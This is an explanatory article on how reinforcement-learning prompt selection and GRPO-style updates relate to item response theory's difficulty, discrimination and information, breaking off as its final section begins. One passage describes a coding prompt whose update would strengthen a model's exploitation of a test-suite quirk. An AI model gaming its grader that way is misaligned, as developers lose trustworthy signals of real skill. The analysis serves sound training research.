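# Which prompts a model learns from in reinforcement learning, explained with item discrimination theory

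## Why do training runs favour prompts the model sometimes gets right?

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later stages train it to follow instructions, solve problems and behave as its developers intend. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader marks the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with good marks more likely.

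Most of the learning comes from prompts, or training tasks, that the current model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and many developers include more of these in their training runs. Adaptive tests in education similarly pick questions near the examinee's level, because examiners learn little from a question that is far too easy or far too hard. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind such tests, describes each question by its difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. Whether the similarity between the two practices is more than superficial depends on how the training algorithms work.

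### From a prompt to an update

A rollout is one answer that the model samples for a prompt. For a task with many steps, such as repairing a program, the rollout includes every step. A grader gives each rollout a reward. The grader may be a checker that compares a final number with the known answer, a test suite that runs the model's code, a second model that applies a rubric, or a reward model trained to predict human preferences. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The prompt's pass rate, p, is the probability that a rollout passes. It depends on both the model and the prompt, so it changes during training.

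For any rollout, we can compute which direction to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. A policy-gradient algorithm (the "policy" is the model, viewed as choosing outputs) multiplies each rollout's direction by a number for how good the rollout was, averages the results, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. That number, called the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the reward the model usually gets on the prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value.

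The algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves memory and compute by dropping the second network. GRPO draws a group of G rollouts on the same prompt, uses their mean reward as the baseline, and divides each rollout's difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation. Because the advantage depends only on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, GRPO runs usually draw many more samples per prompt than PPO runs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, though groups of 8 or 16 are common.

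### A group of eight by hand

If the model answers one prompt eight times and k of the answers pass, the mean reward is k/8 and the standard deviation, σ, is √(k(8 − k))/8.

| Passes (k) | Mean reward | σ | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When four of the eight answers pass, the algorithm pushes each passing answer up as strongly as it pushes each failing answer down. When seven pass, it pushes the one failing answer down strongly and each passing answer up a seventh as strongly. When none or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses 0.0001.

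A group is unanimous if its attempts all pass or all fail. The reward adds nothing to the update for such a group because the algorithm compares each attempt only with the others in the group. The model may still be able to learn from the prompt, since an algorithm that compared each reward with a fixed reference value would still produce an update. Other terms in the loss, such as a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, can also contribute to the update for a unanimous group.

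For mixed groups there is an exact result. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the GRPO update on a prompt is

σ × (average direction of the passing rollouts − average direction of the failing rollouts), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

The proof starts from the advantages, which are (G − k)/(Gσ) for each pass and −k/(Gσ) for each fail. Averaged over the group, the k passes contribute k(G − k)/(G²σ) times their mean direction, and the fails contribute minus the same factor times theirs. Since σ² is k(G − k)/G², the factor reduces to σ. In the group with seven passes, for example, 7 × 0.378 / 8 and 2.646 / 8 both equal 0.331.

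So the standard deviation that GRPO divides by also scales the update. It is largest when half the group's answers pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. This result applies to the first update after sampling and leaves out the clipping that GRPO uses to limit large changes. It also determines only one of the update's two factors. The other, the contrast between passes and fails, can differ in size between prompts with the same pass rate.

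### With and without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to GRPO's division by σ. Because σ is small for very easy and very hard prompts, dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by σ. It also removes a division by answer length that had softened the penalty on long wrong answers.

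In the group with seven passes, Dr. GRPO's advantages are +0.125 and −0.875, which scale the contrast by σ² instead of σ. That factor is 0.109 for this group and 0.25 for an even split, compared with 0.331 and 0.5 under GRPO. If the contrasts are equally long, a seven-to-one group's update is therefore 66% as large as an even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

The word "bias" easily misleads here because GRPO favours very easy and very hard prompts only by comparison with Dr. GRPO, and both methods favour prompts in the middle. Under GRPO, a group's average advantage, ignoring signs, is 0.66 with seven passes and 1 with four. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes GRPO as giving larger advantages to very easy and very hard prompts than to prompts near 50/50, but this is true only of the rare outcome in a lopsided group, such as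 the −2.65 in the table. When Bay and Yearick simulated training at G = 8 on a realistic spread of difficulties, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 supplied 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

Both forms are in current use. All five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group mean without dividing. The choice also changes what the run as a whole maximises, but with either form the model can't learn from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

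### How often groups are unanimous

If the rollouts are independent, all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a unanimous group is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% |

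The waste in a real run depends on how many prompts have pass rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculated this for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems whose published data include 64 logged attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. The formula gives 44% unanimous groups at G = 8, and drawing groups of eight directly from the logged attempts gave 43%. The share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64.

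All 64 attempts had the same outcome on 11.2% of the problems (4.0% never solved, 7.2% always solved). Some of the never-solved problems would still yield a mixed group with enough attempts, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has about a 53% chance of showing no success in 64. Bay and Yearick call the whole share irreducible on the grounds that no group size can produce a mixed group from a prompt whose pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, but 64 attempts are too few to establish that a pass rate is exactly 0 or 1.

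Live training gives similar figures. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on uniformly drawn mathematics problems with G = 8, and only 45.8% and 53.4% of the groups were mixed. On logic puzzles the shares were 37.2% and 42.8%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 prompts through five GRPO runs and found that hard prompts differed from easier ones mainly in how often a usable group formed. The evidence did not support the explanation that division by σ held the hard prompts back.

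### Discarding unanimous groups

A run that doesn't account for this still learns mostly from prompts the model sometimes gets right, but only part of each batch is useful, and that part shrinks as the model masters more of the material. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, added dynamic sampling to address this problem after the share of prompts with perfect accuracy was seen to rise throughout training.

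Their procedure draws a batch of prompts and samples G rollouts on each; their runs used batches of 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The grader marks every rollout. The training program discards each group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and puts the mixed groups into a buffer. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the batch needs, the program draws more prompts and repeats the process. It computes advantages and updates the model only when the buffer is full. Every update therefore uses a full batch of mixed groups, but the program has to generate extra rollouts that it never uses for training.

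A prompt's chance of surviving this procedure is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At G = 8, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets into the buffer about three times as often as one at 0.05, and about thirteen times as often as one at 0.01. Plain GRPO also favours prompts with mixed results, since groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail contribute nothing. Dynamic sampling replaces those groups with more groups that have mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes hard prompts likely to drop out, which confines training to prompts of middling difficulty, and proposes varying the number of rollouts per prompt instead.

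"Dynamic sampling" can also refer to a different rule. In the comparisons by Ellison and colleagues, it means resampling answers to the same prompt, up to a limit, until the group contains both right and wrong answers. This keeps the mix of prompts much closer to uniform, so results for one version may not hold for the other.

Some developers discard more than the unanimous groups. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model of 106 billion parameters. In the reasoning stage, the team draws 1,024 prompts, four times as many as it needs, with 16 rollouts each. It keeps only groups whose mean reward is above 0 and at most 0.8, which means one to twelve passes. The team justifies the upper limit by saying that nearly all-pass groups give negligible gradient. But by Bay and Yearick's identity, a group with 13 passes out of 16 still has 78%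 of the weight of an even split under GRPO's scaling, and 61% without dividing by the standard deviation. The cut-off at 0.8 is better understood as a decision to use the batch for harder prompts.

### Filtering before training and predicting during it

Dynamic sampling acts after the model has generated its rollouts, but a pass-rate filter can act before training begins. Developers sample a few answers to every prompt from the starting model, estimate the pass rates, and delete the prompts outside a chosen range. For its coding stage, the Rufus-Air team sampled four answers per problem and removed the problems that the model solved all four times. They kept the problems it never solved, hoping that later rollouts would solve them, and ran the filter only once.

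*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets a stricter rule, keeping a prompt only if at least two sampled answers pass and at least two fail. The rule allows as few as four samples, in which case exactly two must pass. Even a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 would then be dropped 62.5% of the time.

Pass-rate estimates also go out of date as the model improves. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, handles this with a schedule. It removes the prompts that the starting model always passes, then lowers the target pass rate of the batches over the run, so that easier prompts come first. When progress stalls, it measures the pass rates again with the best checkpoint so far and builds a new schedule.

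Developers can also predict each prompt's current pass rate during training and choose prompts before generating any answers. ThinkPrior, a system by Sha and colleagues, keeps a running count of passes and fails for each prompt. A smaller model's answers supply the starting counts, and every new group updates them. The system then selects the prompts with the highest expected chance of a mixed group. That chance depends on how uncertain the pass rate is, as well as on its estimated value. A prompt known to have a pass rate of 0.5 gives a mixed group of eight 99% of the time. If nothing is known about a prompt, so that every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average pass rate is also 0.5, but the chance of a mixed group is only 78%. Such predictions can avoid rollouts that dynamic sampling would generate and discard, though the counts lag behind the current model because they include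 results from older versions.

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) combine all of these in a single run. Their *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. For the first reinforcement-learning stage, they kept 84,604 prompts with earlier pass rates of at most 0.75, most of them well below that. During training on tasks with checkable answers, they use dynamic sampling with groups of 16. They also replace GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation, with the group's mean reward in every stage except the last, which trains chat style and instruction following. With the mean as divisor, the algebra above gives a factor in front of the contrast equal to the share of rollouts that fail: 0.94 for a group with one pass in 16, 0.5 for an even split and 0.06 for a group with 15 passes. The run therefore favours contested prompts, and among those it strongly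 favours the hard ones.

Zyphra's second stage uses 400 puzzle generators, each with an adjustable difficulty setting. Before training, Washbourne and colleagues fit a logistic curve from item response theory to estimate how the pass rate falls as the setting rises, and they start each generator where the model should pass half the time. In item response theory, an answer carries the most information at that point on the curve, and they give this as their reason for aiming at one half. During training, the setting goes up a step when more than 70% of a group passes and down a step when none does.

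## What do difficulty, discrimination and information mean for a prompt?

The curve that Zyphra fitted to its puzzle generators comes from item response theory, the theory behind school and aptitude tests. In this theory, each examinee has a position on a scale, each question has a curve, and each right or wrong answer is evidence of the examinee's position. Test theorists call a question an "item" and an examinee's position "ability", written θ (theta). They use "ability" even when a questionnaire measures an attitude or a personality trait.

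### The item curve

An item curve shows how the chance of passing an item rises with ability. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed curves that differ in only one number, the item's difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An examinee whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b passes half the time. The chance of passing is 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the zero point of the scale is a convention.

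Rasch's curves all rise equally steeply, but real questions differ in this respect. The two-parameter model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, therefore gives each item a discrimination a as well:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When an examinee improves from half a unit below an item's difficulty to half a unit above it, the chance of passing rises from 27% to 73% if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only from 44% to 56% if a is 0.5. An examiner would need many questions with the lower discrimination to notice the improvement. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of 1.7 million student answers, attributes low discrimination to guessing, ambiguous wording and complexity unrelated to the skill.

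Test makers had a simpler measure of discrimination before these curves. Classical test theory uses the correlation between people's scores on one item and their scores on the whole test, as *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains. If people who do well overall do no better than others on the item, the item is usually flawed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a search that used such correlations to find faulty questions in nine AI benchmarks. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, often because the answer key was wrong.

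A test can also fail to separate examinees because it is too easy for all of them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems. On one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. The narrow spread on MATH 500 could come from curves that rise slowly, or from steep curves on which all three models have already reached the flat top, and three high scores aren't enough to tell which.

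Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter because examinees who know nothing sometimes pass by guessing. The three-parameter model raises the curve's lower limit from zero to a guessing rate c, which is about 0.25 with four options. The difficulty b is then the ability at which the chance of passing is halfway between c and 1.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose an examiner knows an item's curve and wants to estimate θ from one answer. The answer helps if a small change in θ would noticeably change its probability. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. They take the logarithm of the answer's probability, differentiate it with respect to θ, square the result, and average over the possible answers.

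Write p′ for the slope of the item curve. A pass has probability p, and the derivative of its logarithm is p′/p. A fail has probability 1 − p, and the derivative of its logarithm is −p′/(1 − p). The average of the squares is

p × (p′/p)² + (1 − p) × (p′/(1 − p))² = p′² / (p(1 − p)).

This is the general formula that Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, use for any item curve. In the two-parameter model, the slope p′ is a·p(1 − p), so the item information is

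I = a² p(1 − p).

For a given discrimination, information is highest when the examinee passes half the time and zero when the outcome is certain. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the information at the same pass rate.

Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of half a unit therefore requires a total of 4. Items with a = 1 that the examinee passes half the time supply 0.25 each, so 16 of them are enough. If the examinee passes them 95% of the time, the examiner needs about 84. Four items with a = 2 that the examinee passes half the time would also be enough.

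Guessing raises the pass rate at which an item is most informative. With four options and a guessing rate of 0.25, the general formula puts that pass rate at about 68%, and the information there is 38% lower than at the peak of an otherwise identical item that can't be guessed. The effect on reinforcement learning is more serious at the bottom of the curve. A model that picks among four options at random has a pass rate of 25%. With groups of eight, 90% of its groups contain both passes and fails, so dynamic sampling would keep them, even though the information is zero because the pass rate doesn't change with ability there.

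### Choosing the next question

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1980 that a test should give each examinee the items that carry the most information at that examinee's ability level. Since nobody knows this level in advance, an adaptive test chooses items using its latest estimate of it.

In the procedure Chang and Ying describe for Rasch items, the computer gives one item, then harder ones after a right answer or easier ones after a wrong answer, until the examinee has at least one pass and one fail. Until then no finite ability fits best, because an examinee who has only passed could be arbitrarily good. The computer then repeatedly finds the ability that best explains the answers so far and gives an item of exactly that difficulty. Chang and Ying prove that the estimate converges to the true ability and that its variance approaches 4/n after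 n items, the smallest possible for any selection of Rasch items. Graduate and business school admissions tests such as the GRE and GMAT grew out of the same idea.

When items differ in discrimination, picking the most informative one can be a mistake if the ability estimate is still rough. An item whose difficulty matches the examinee's ability exactly gives more information the steeper its curve, without limit, but a very steep item is almost useless if the match is poor. For an examinee one unit away from the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 has an information of 0.42, while one with a = 6 has only 0.09. Chang and Ying construct a case with ever steeper items in which the estimate can settle permanently on the wrong ability. They recommend using the less discriminating items early, while the estimate is rough, and saving the more discriminating ones for later.

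In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models during pretraining. They fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then gave each checkpoint (a saved version of a model partway through training) the items most informative at its estimated ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the resulting scores predicted results on a related benchmark better than scores from randomly selected items and fluctuated less from checkpoint to checkpoint, with fifty times fewer items. They also simulated 50 checkpoints of steadily rising ability on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end.

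An adaptive test picks items that are informative but not typical. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tests one evolving AI agent, warns that the raw pass rate on the selected questions may not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. An adaptive test corrects for this by reporting an ability estimate that accounts for the difficulty of the chosen items. A training run that favours contested prompts selects in a similar way but has no such built-in correction.

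### A prompt as an item

The terms carry over to reinforcement learning as follows.

| Test theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Examinee | The model at one point in training |
| Item | A prompt together with its grader |
| Response | One rollout, marked pass or fail |
| Chance of passing (p) | The prompt's pass rate |
| Ability (θ) | The model's level on the skill or disposition that the run trains |
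| Difficulty (b) | The level at which the model passes half the time |
| Discrimination (a) | How steeply the pass rate rises with that level |

The grader has to be part of the item because it helps determine the curve. A stricter rubric makes the same prompt more difficult, and an unreliable grader makes it less discriminating. If a grader wrongly marks 10% of the rollouts that deserve to pass and 10% of those that deserve to fail, a prompt with a 50% pass rate keeps that rate but loses 36% of its information.

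A prompt's pass rate depends on the model's ability and the prompt's discrimination as well as its difficulty, though developers often call a prompt hard because its pass rate is low. A pass rate of 27% could belong to a prompt with discrimination a = 2 and a difficulty half a unit above the model's ability, or to one with a = 0.5 and a difficulty two units above it. The model would reach 50% on the first prompt with a quarter of the improvement in ability that the second requires.

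A developer can sample a model's answer to the same prompt as often as needed. An examiner can't get repeated independent answers from a person, who remembers the question, so the examiner sees only one outcome and not the person's chance of passing. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that repeated sampling makes a model's pass rate measurable, so researchers can test assumptions about item curves that psychometricians had to accept without testing.

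Repeated sampling doesn't replace a variety of items, though. Sixty-four rollouts on one prompt give a good estimate of that prompt's pass rate, but they are a worse measure of the model's ability than single rollouts on 64 different prompts would be, because any oddity of the one prompt affects all 64 results.

The scale in the theory can measure something other than skill. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits two-parameter curves to safety benchmarks, where passing means answering safely. On AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, most items carry very little information at the level of the median model, and a small number of highly discriminating items supply most of the total. On a fourth benchmark, SimpleSafety, the information is spread more evenly.

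In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat each rollout, rather than the model, as an examinee and each rubric criterion as an item. They estimate a rollout's quality from which criteria it meets, then use that estimate as the reward in GRPO. Two rollouts that meet the same number of criteria can therefore receive different rewards. The method changes how the grader scores answers to a prompt but doesn't address which prompts the run should use.

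### Information and the GRPO update

So far, information has meant how much an observer learns about the model from a rollout. Learning about the model is closely related to changing it, which is the purpose of training.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the average GRPO update as groups become large. On each prompt, the update approaches the gradient of the pass rate p, divided by the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail reward, √(p(1 − p)). The result equals the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximises this increasing function of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself.

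To connect this with test theory, assume that a change in the model's parameters affects every pass rate only through ability. The gradient of a prompt's pass rate is then the slope of its item curve, a·p(1 − p), times the gradient of ability, which is the same for all prompts. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) leaves

a √(p(1 − p)),

which is the square root of the item information a²p(1 − p). The match doesn't depend on the two-parameter model. For any rising item curve, information is p′²/(p(1 − p)) and the large-group GRPO update along ability is p′/√(p(1 − p)).

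Discrimination also gives a meaning to the factor that multiplies σ in Bay and Yearick's identity, the contrast between passing and failing rollouts. The rollouts' gradient directions average to zero over everything the model might write, so the expected contrast equals the gradient of the pass rate divided by p(1 − p). Along the ability direction, this is exactly the discrimination a. A prompt is therefore discriminating when its passes and fails differ in a way that reflects the ability, rather than mostly by luck.

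Other divisors change how the update depends on the pass rate, but discrimination enters the update in the same way for all of them. Davis and Recht derive the first two objectives below directly. They show that averaging over correct answers alone leads to the logarithm of p, and that dividing by the variance leads to something close to the log-odds. Dividing by the group mean also gives the logarithm of p for large groups.

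| Divisor | What the run maximises | Update along ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | p | a·p(1 − p) |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | a·√(p(1 − p)) |
| Group mean (most of Zyphra's stages) | log p | a·(1 − p) |
| Variance | log-odds of p | a |

The match with information doesn't prove that GRPO's choice is best. Item information is the right quantity for estimating ability precisely, but there is no theorem that updates proportional to its square root raise ability fastest. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate.

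### Three prompts at the same ability

Consider a model at ability 0 and three prompts. The last column gives the average GRPO update along ability for groups of eight.

| Prompt | a | b | Pass rate | Information | Dr. GRPO, large groups | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, discriminating | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Contested, weak | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
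| Easy, discriminating | 2 | −1.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

A pass-rate filter treats the two contested prompts the same, although one has 16 times the information of the other. A filter centred on 50% would also discard the easy prompt and keep the weak one, even though the easy one has almost three times the information. With large groups, the GRPO update along ability is 1.7 times as large for the easy prompt as for the weak one.

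However, the easy prompt's advantage depends on the algorithm. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for finite groups that amounts to replacing √(p(1 − p)) with the average of σ over the possible groups. For groups of eight, the correction makes little difference at a pass rate of 0.5 but roughly halves the update at 0.95, where 68% of groups are unanimous. The easy prompt and the weak prompt are then almost level. With groups of 16, the easy prompt leads again, by 0.30 to 0.24. Under Dr. GRPO, the weak prompt stays ahead at every group size.

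Dynamic sampling discards the easy prompt's unanimous groups. The remaining groups have an average update of 0.70, compared with 0.23 for the weak prompt. The easy prompt therefore gives a larger update per place in the batch, but the two prompts give about the same update per rollout generated.

Discrimination also determines how much a model must improve for a prompt's pass rate to climb from 5% to 95%. In the two-parameter model, this range spans about 5.9 divided by a in units of ability, which is about 3 units for a prompt with a = 2 and nearly 12 for one with a = 0.5. If difficulties are spread evenly, a prompt with a = 0.5 is therefore four times as likely as one with a = 2 to be in this range at any given moment. A pass-rate filter will tend to fill the batch with prompts whose outcomes depend little on the ability, unless the developer has already removed them.

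As a prompt's pass rate rises from 0 to 1, the prompt adds a total of π to the function that GRPO maximises. This total is the same for every prompt, but a more discriminating prompt adds it over a smaller improvement in the model.

### Where training departs from testing

The square-root relation leaves out the sign of the discrimination, a. A prompt with a wrong answer key can have negative discrimination, which means better models pass it less often. Since information depends on a², an item with a = −1 is as informative as one with a = 1, and an examiner who knew about the error could reverse the scoring. The GRPO update depends on a itself, so the same prompt would push ability down. Test makers usually avoid this problem by requiring a to be positive, but a training set can include prompts with negative a. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their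 benchmarks had wrong labels.

In *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) list as an important assumption that the examinee's true ability stays constant during the test. In reinforcement learning, the examinee is the model, and training is meant to change its ability, so pass-rate estimates built from past results lag behind the model. Okonkwo and colleagues observed this lag in two methods that choose prompts from such estimates. Both aimed for prompts of intermediate difficulty but drifted towards prompts with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8.

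Their method adds an expected gain to every prompt's estimate before each update. If all prompts gain equally in log-odds, as they would in the Rasch model, pass rates near one half change most and those near 0 or 1 hardly change. This corrects the estimates as long as the improvement is shared across prompts. The model's ability still changes, but the change can be tracked, so it is no reason to give up the comparison with testing.

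Difficulty and discrimination describe how the pass rate varies across examinees, but a single checkpoint of a model gives only one pass rate per prompt. A pass rate of 50% shows that the prompt's difficulty, *b*, equals the model's ability, but it doesn't determine the prompt's discrimination, *a*. To estimate both, a developer needs pass rates from several checkpoints of the same run or from a collection of different models.

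These two sources can disagree. A prompt may separate large models from small ones because it depends on a fact that only the large ones learned in pretraining, but its pass rate may hardly change as reinforcement learning improves one of them. For training, the relevant discrimination is between stages of the run itself. Checkpoints come closer to measuring this, but they only cover the run so far. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes that difficulty estimates of this kind can't predict how hard an item is if no system has solved it yet.

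Ignoring discrimination seems to matter more in some settings than in others. Yazdani and colleagues predicted whether a rollout would meet one rubric criterion from whether it met the others. Across all pairs of a met and an unmet criterion, their full model ranked the met one higher 79.5% of the time. A version that gave every criterion the same discrimination did so 79.4% of the time, so letting discrimination vary barely improved these predictions. On the safety benchmarks with a few dominant items, however, treating all items as equally discriminating would miss where most of the information is. The two results concern different kinds of item, and neither measures how training on them affects a model.

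A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will beat a rival on some prompts and lose to it on others, and a single ability score cannot describe that. Multidimensional item response theory gives the examinee several abilities and gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. An adaptive test can then choose items that reduce the remaining uncertainty about those abilities. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* gives extra weight to items that measure an ability that earlier items have left uncertain.

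GRPO has no comparable rule. When a prompt discriminates on several abilities, GRPO pushes each one in proportion to the prompt's discrimination on it, whether or not the developer cares about that ability. A coding prompt may separate careful programmers from careless ones, and also separate models that have learned a quirk of the test suite from those that haven't. Passing and failing answers would then differ in both respects, and the update would strengthen both the care and the use of the quirk. The single-ability formula counts only the part of the update along the intended ability, so a large gradient doesn't prove that the prompt discriminates well on that ability.

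Adaptive selection can narrow the range of items further. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulates adaptive tests of two abilities and finds that they repeatedly select only a small subset of item types, because relatively few types are informative for a given examinee. This works for a test, which only has to estimate the examinee's abilities, but a training run that relied on equally few types of prompt would get most of its updates from them.

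One dimension can still be a reasonable approximation within a narrow domain. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability per benchmark than with multidimensional models or a single ability shared by all six benchmarks. This supports placing similar mathematics problems on one scale, but counts against doing the same for a run that mixes mathematics, coding and chat.

Adaptive tests fix each item's parameters before the test begins. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on the items themselves, so their parameters can change. The model can learn the answer to a particular prompt without getting better at anything else, which raises its pass rate on that prompt but not its ability. The prompt's curve has then moved to the left for this model, meaning the prompt has become easier, as a leaked exam question does for people who have seen it.

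The pass rate alone can't distinguish this from real improvement, so a developer has to compare the trained prompts with similar ones the run has never used. Okonkwo and colleagues allow for both kinds of change in their estimates by including a shared gain for all prompts and a random change for each one. However, they acknowledge that their theory of what GRPO maximises assumes that prompts have separate gradients and ignores transfer between them. Yazdani and colleagues kept re-estimating the difficulty and discrimination of their rubric criteria as the model changed. Compared with frozen estimates, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates at the next training step by 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that difficulty and discrimination drifted, though not by much over those runs.

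### Should the model pass half the time, or 85%?

Item information peaks at a pass rate of 50%. However, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* that certain learners improve fastest when they get about 85% of their training examples right.

In this model, the learner chooses between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The signal has a strength Δ, and the learner perceives Δ plus normally distributed noise. It answers correctly if the sum is above zero. Skill is the precision β, which is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The chance of a correct answer is therefore Φ(βΔ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

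The learner follows the gradient of its error rate. The chance of a correct answer rises by Δ·φ(βΔ) per unit of precision β, where Δ is the signal strength and φ is the normal bell curve. A trainer who can choose Δ wants this product to be as large as possible. The product is close to zero when the signal is very weak, because Δ is small, and also when the signal is very strong, because φ(βΔ) is small. It is largest at βΔ = 1, where the learner is right Φ(1) = 84% of the time.

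Simulations matched the calculation. Wilson and colleagues trained a one-layer network at error rates from 1% to 50%, a two-layer network on images of handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. All three learned best at around 85% accuracy. For the digits, changing the training accuracy shifted the final test accuracy by about 10%.

The 50% and 85% targets differ mainly because skill enters the curve differently, rather than because one is for measuring and the other for learning. In item response theory, more ability shifts the examinee along the curve, so a prompt that the model used to fail half the time becomes one that it usually passes. In the model of Wilson and colleagues, more skill makes the curve steeper around a fixed point at 50%. An example at that point contains no signal, so more precision would not help the learner with it.

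Applying both criteria to both models, with normally distributed noise throughout, gives these optimal pass rates:

| | Skill shifts the curve | Skill steepens the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One answer reveals the most about skill | 50% | 94% |
| The pass rate rises fastest with skill | 50% | 84% |

If skill shifts the curve, the same success rate is best for measuring and for learning. If skill steepens it, both optimal rates are well above one half, and the rate for measuring is higher. The 85% figure also depends on the noise. Wilson and colleagues obtain 82% for Laplacian noise and 75% for Cauchy noise, both of which produce extreme values more often than normal noise does.

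Under both theories, difficulty should rise as the learner improves. In the 85% model, precision grows with the square root of training time if the trainer holds the error rate fixed. It grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of time, if the trainer holds the difficulty fixed.

The shifting curve better describes a mathematics problem with a free-form answer. Guessing almost never works, so the pass rate starts near zero, and by the time it reaches 50% the model can already solve the problem some of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this kind of training and finds the strongest learning signal at intermediate pass rates.

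Yes-or-no prompts are closer to the moving-dots task, because a model that knows nothing still passes half of them. With a guessing rate of 0.5, the most informative pass rate under item response theory is 81%. A developer who applied a 50% target to such prompts would select the ones on which the model is guessing.

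## Does favouring contested prompts improve training?

Favouring contested prompts usually improves training by a modest amount. In controlled comparisons on mathematics problems, runs that favour these prompts mostly finish one to four percentage points above runs that draw prompts at random, when both make the same number of updates. If both generate the same number of rollouts instead, most gains shrink to between zero and two points.

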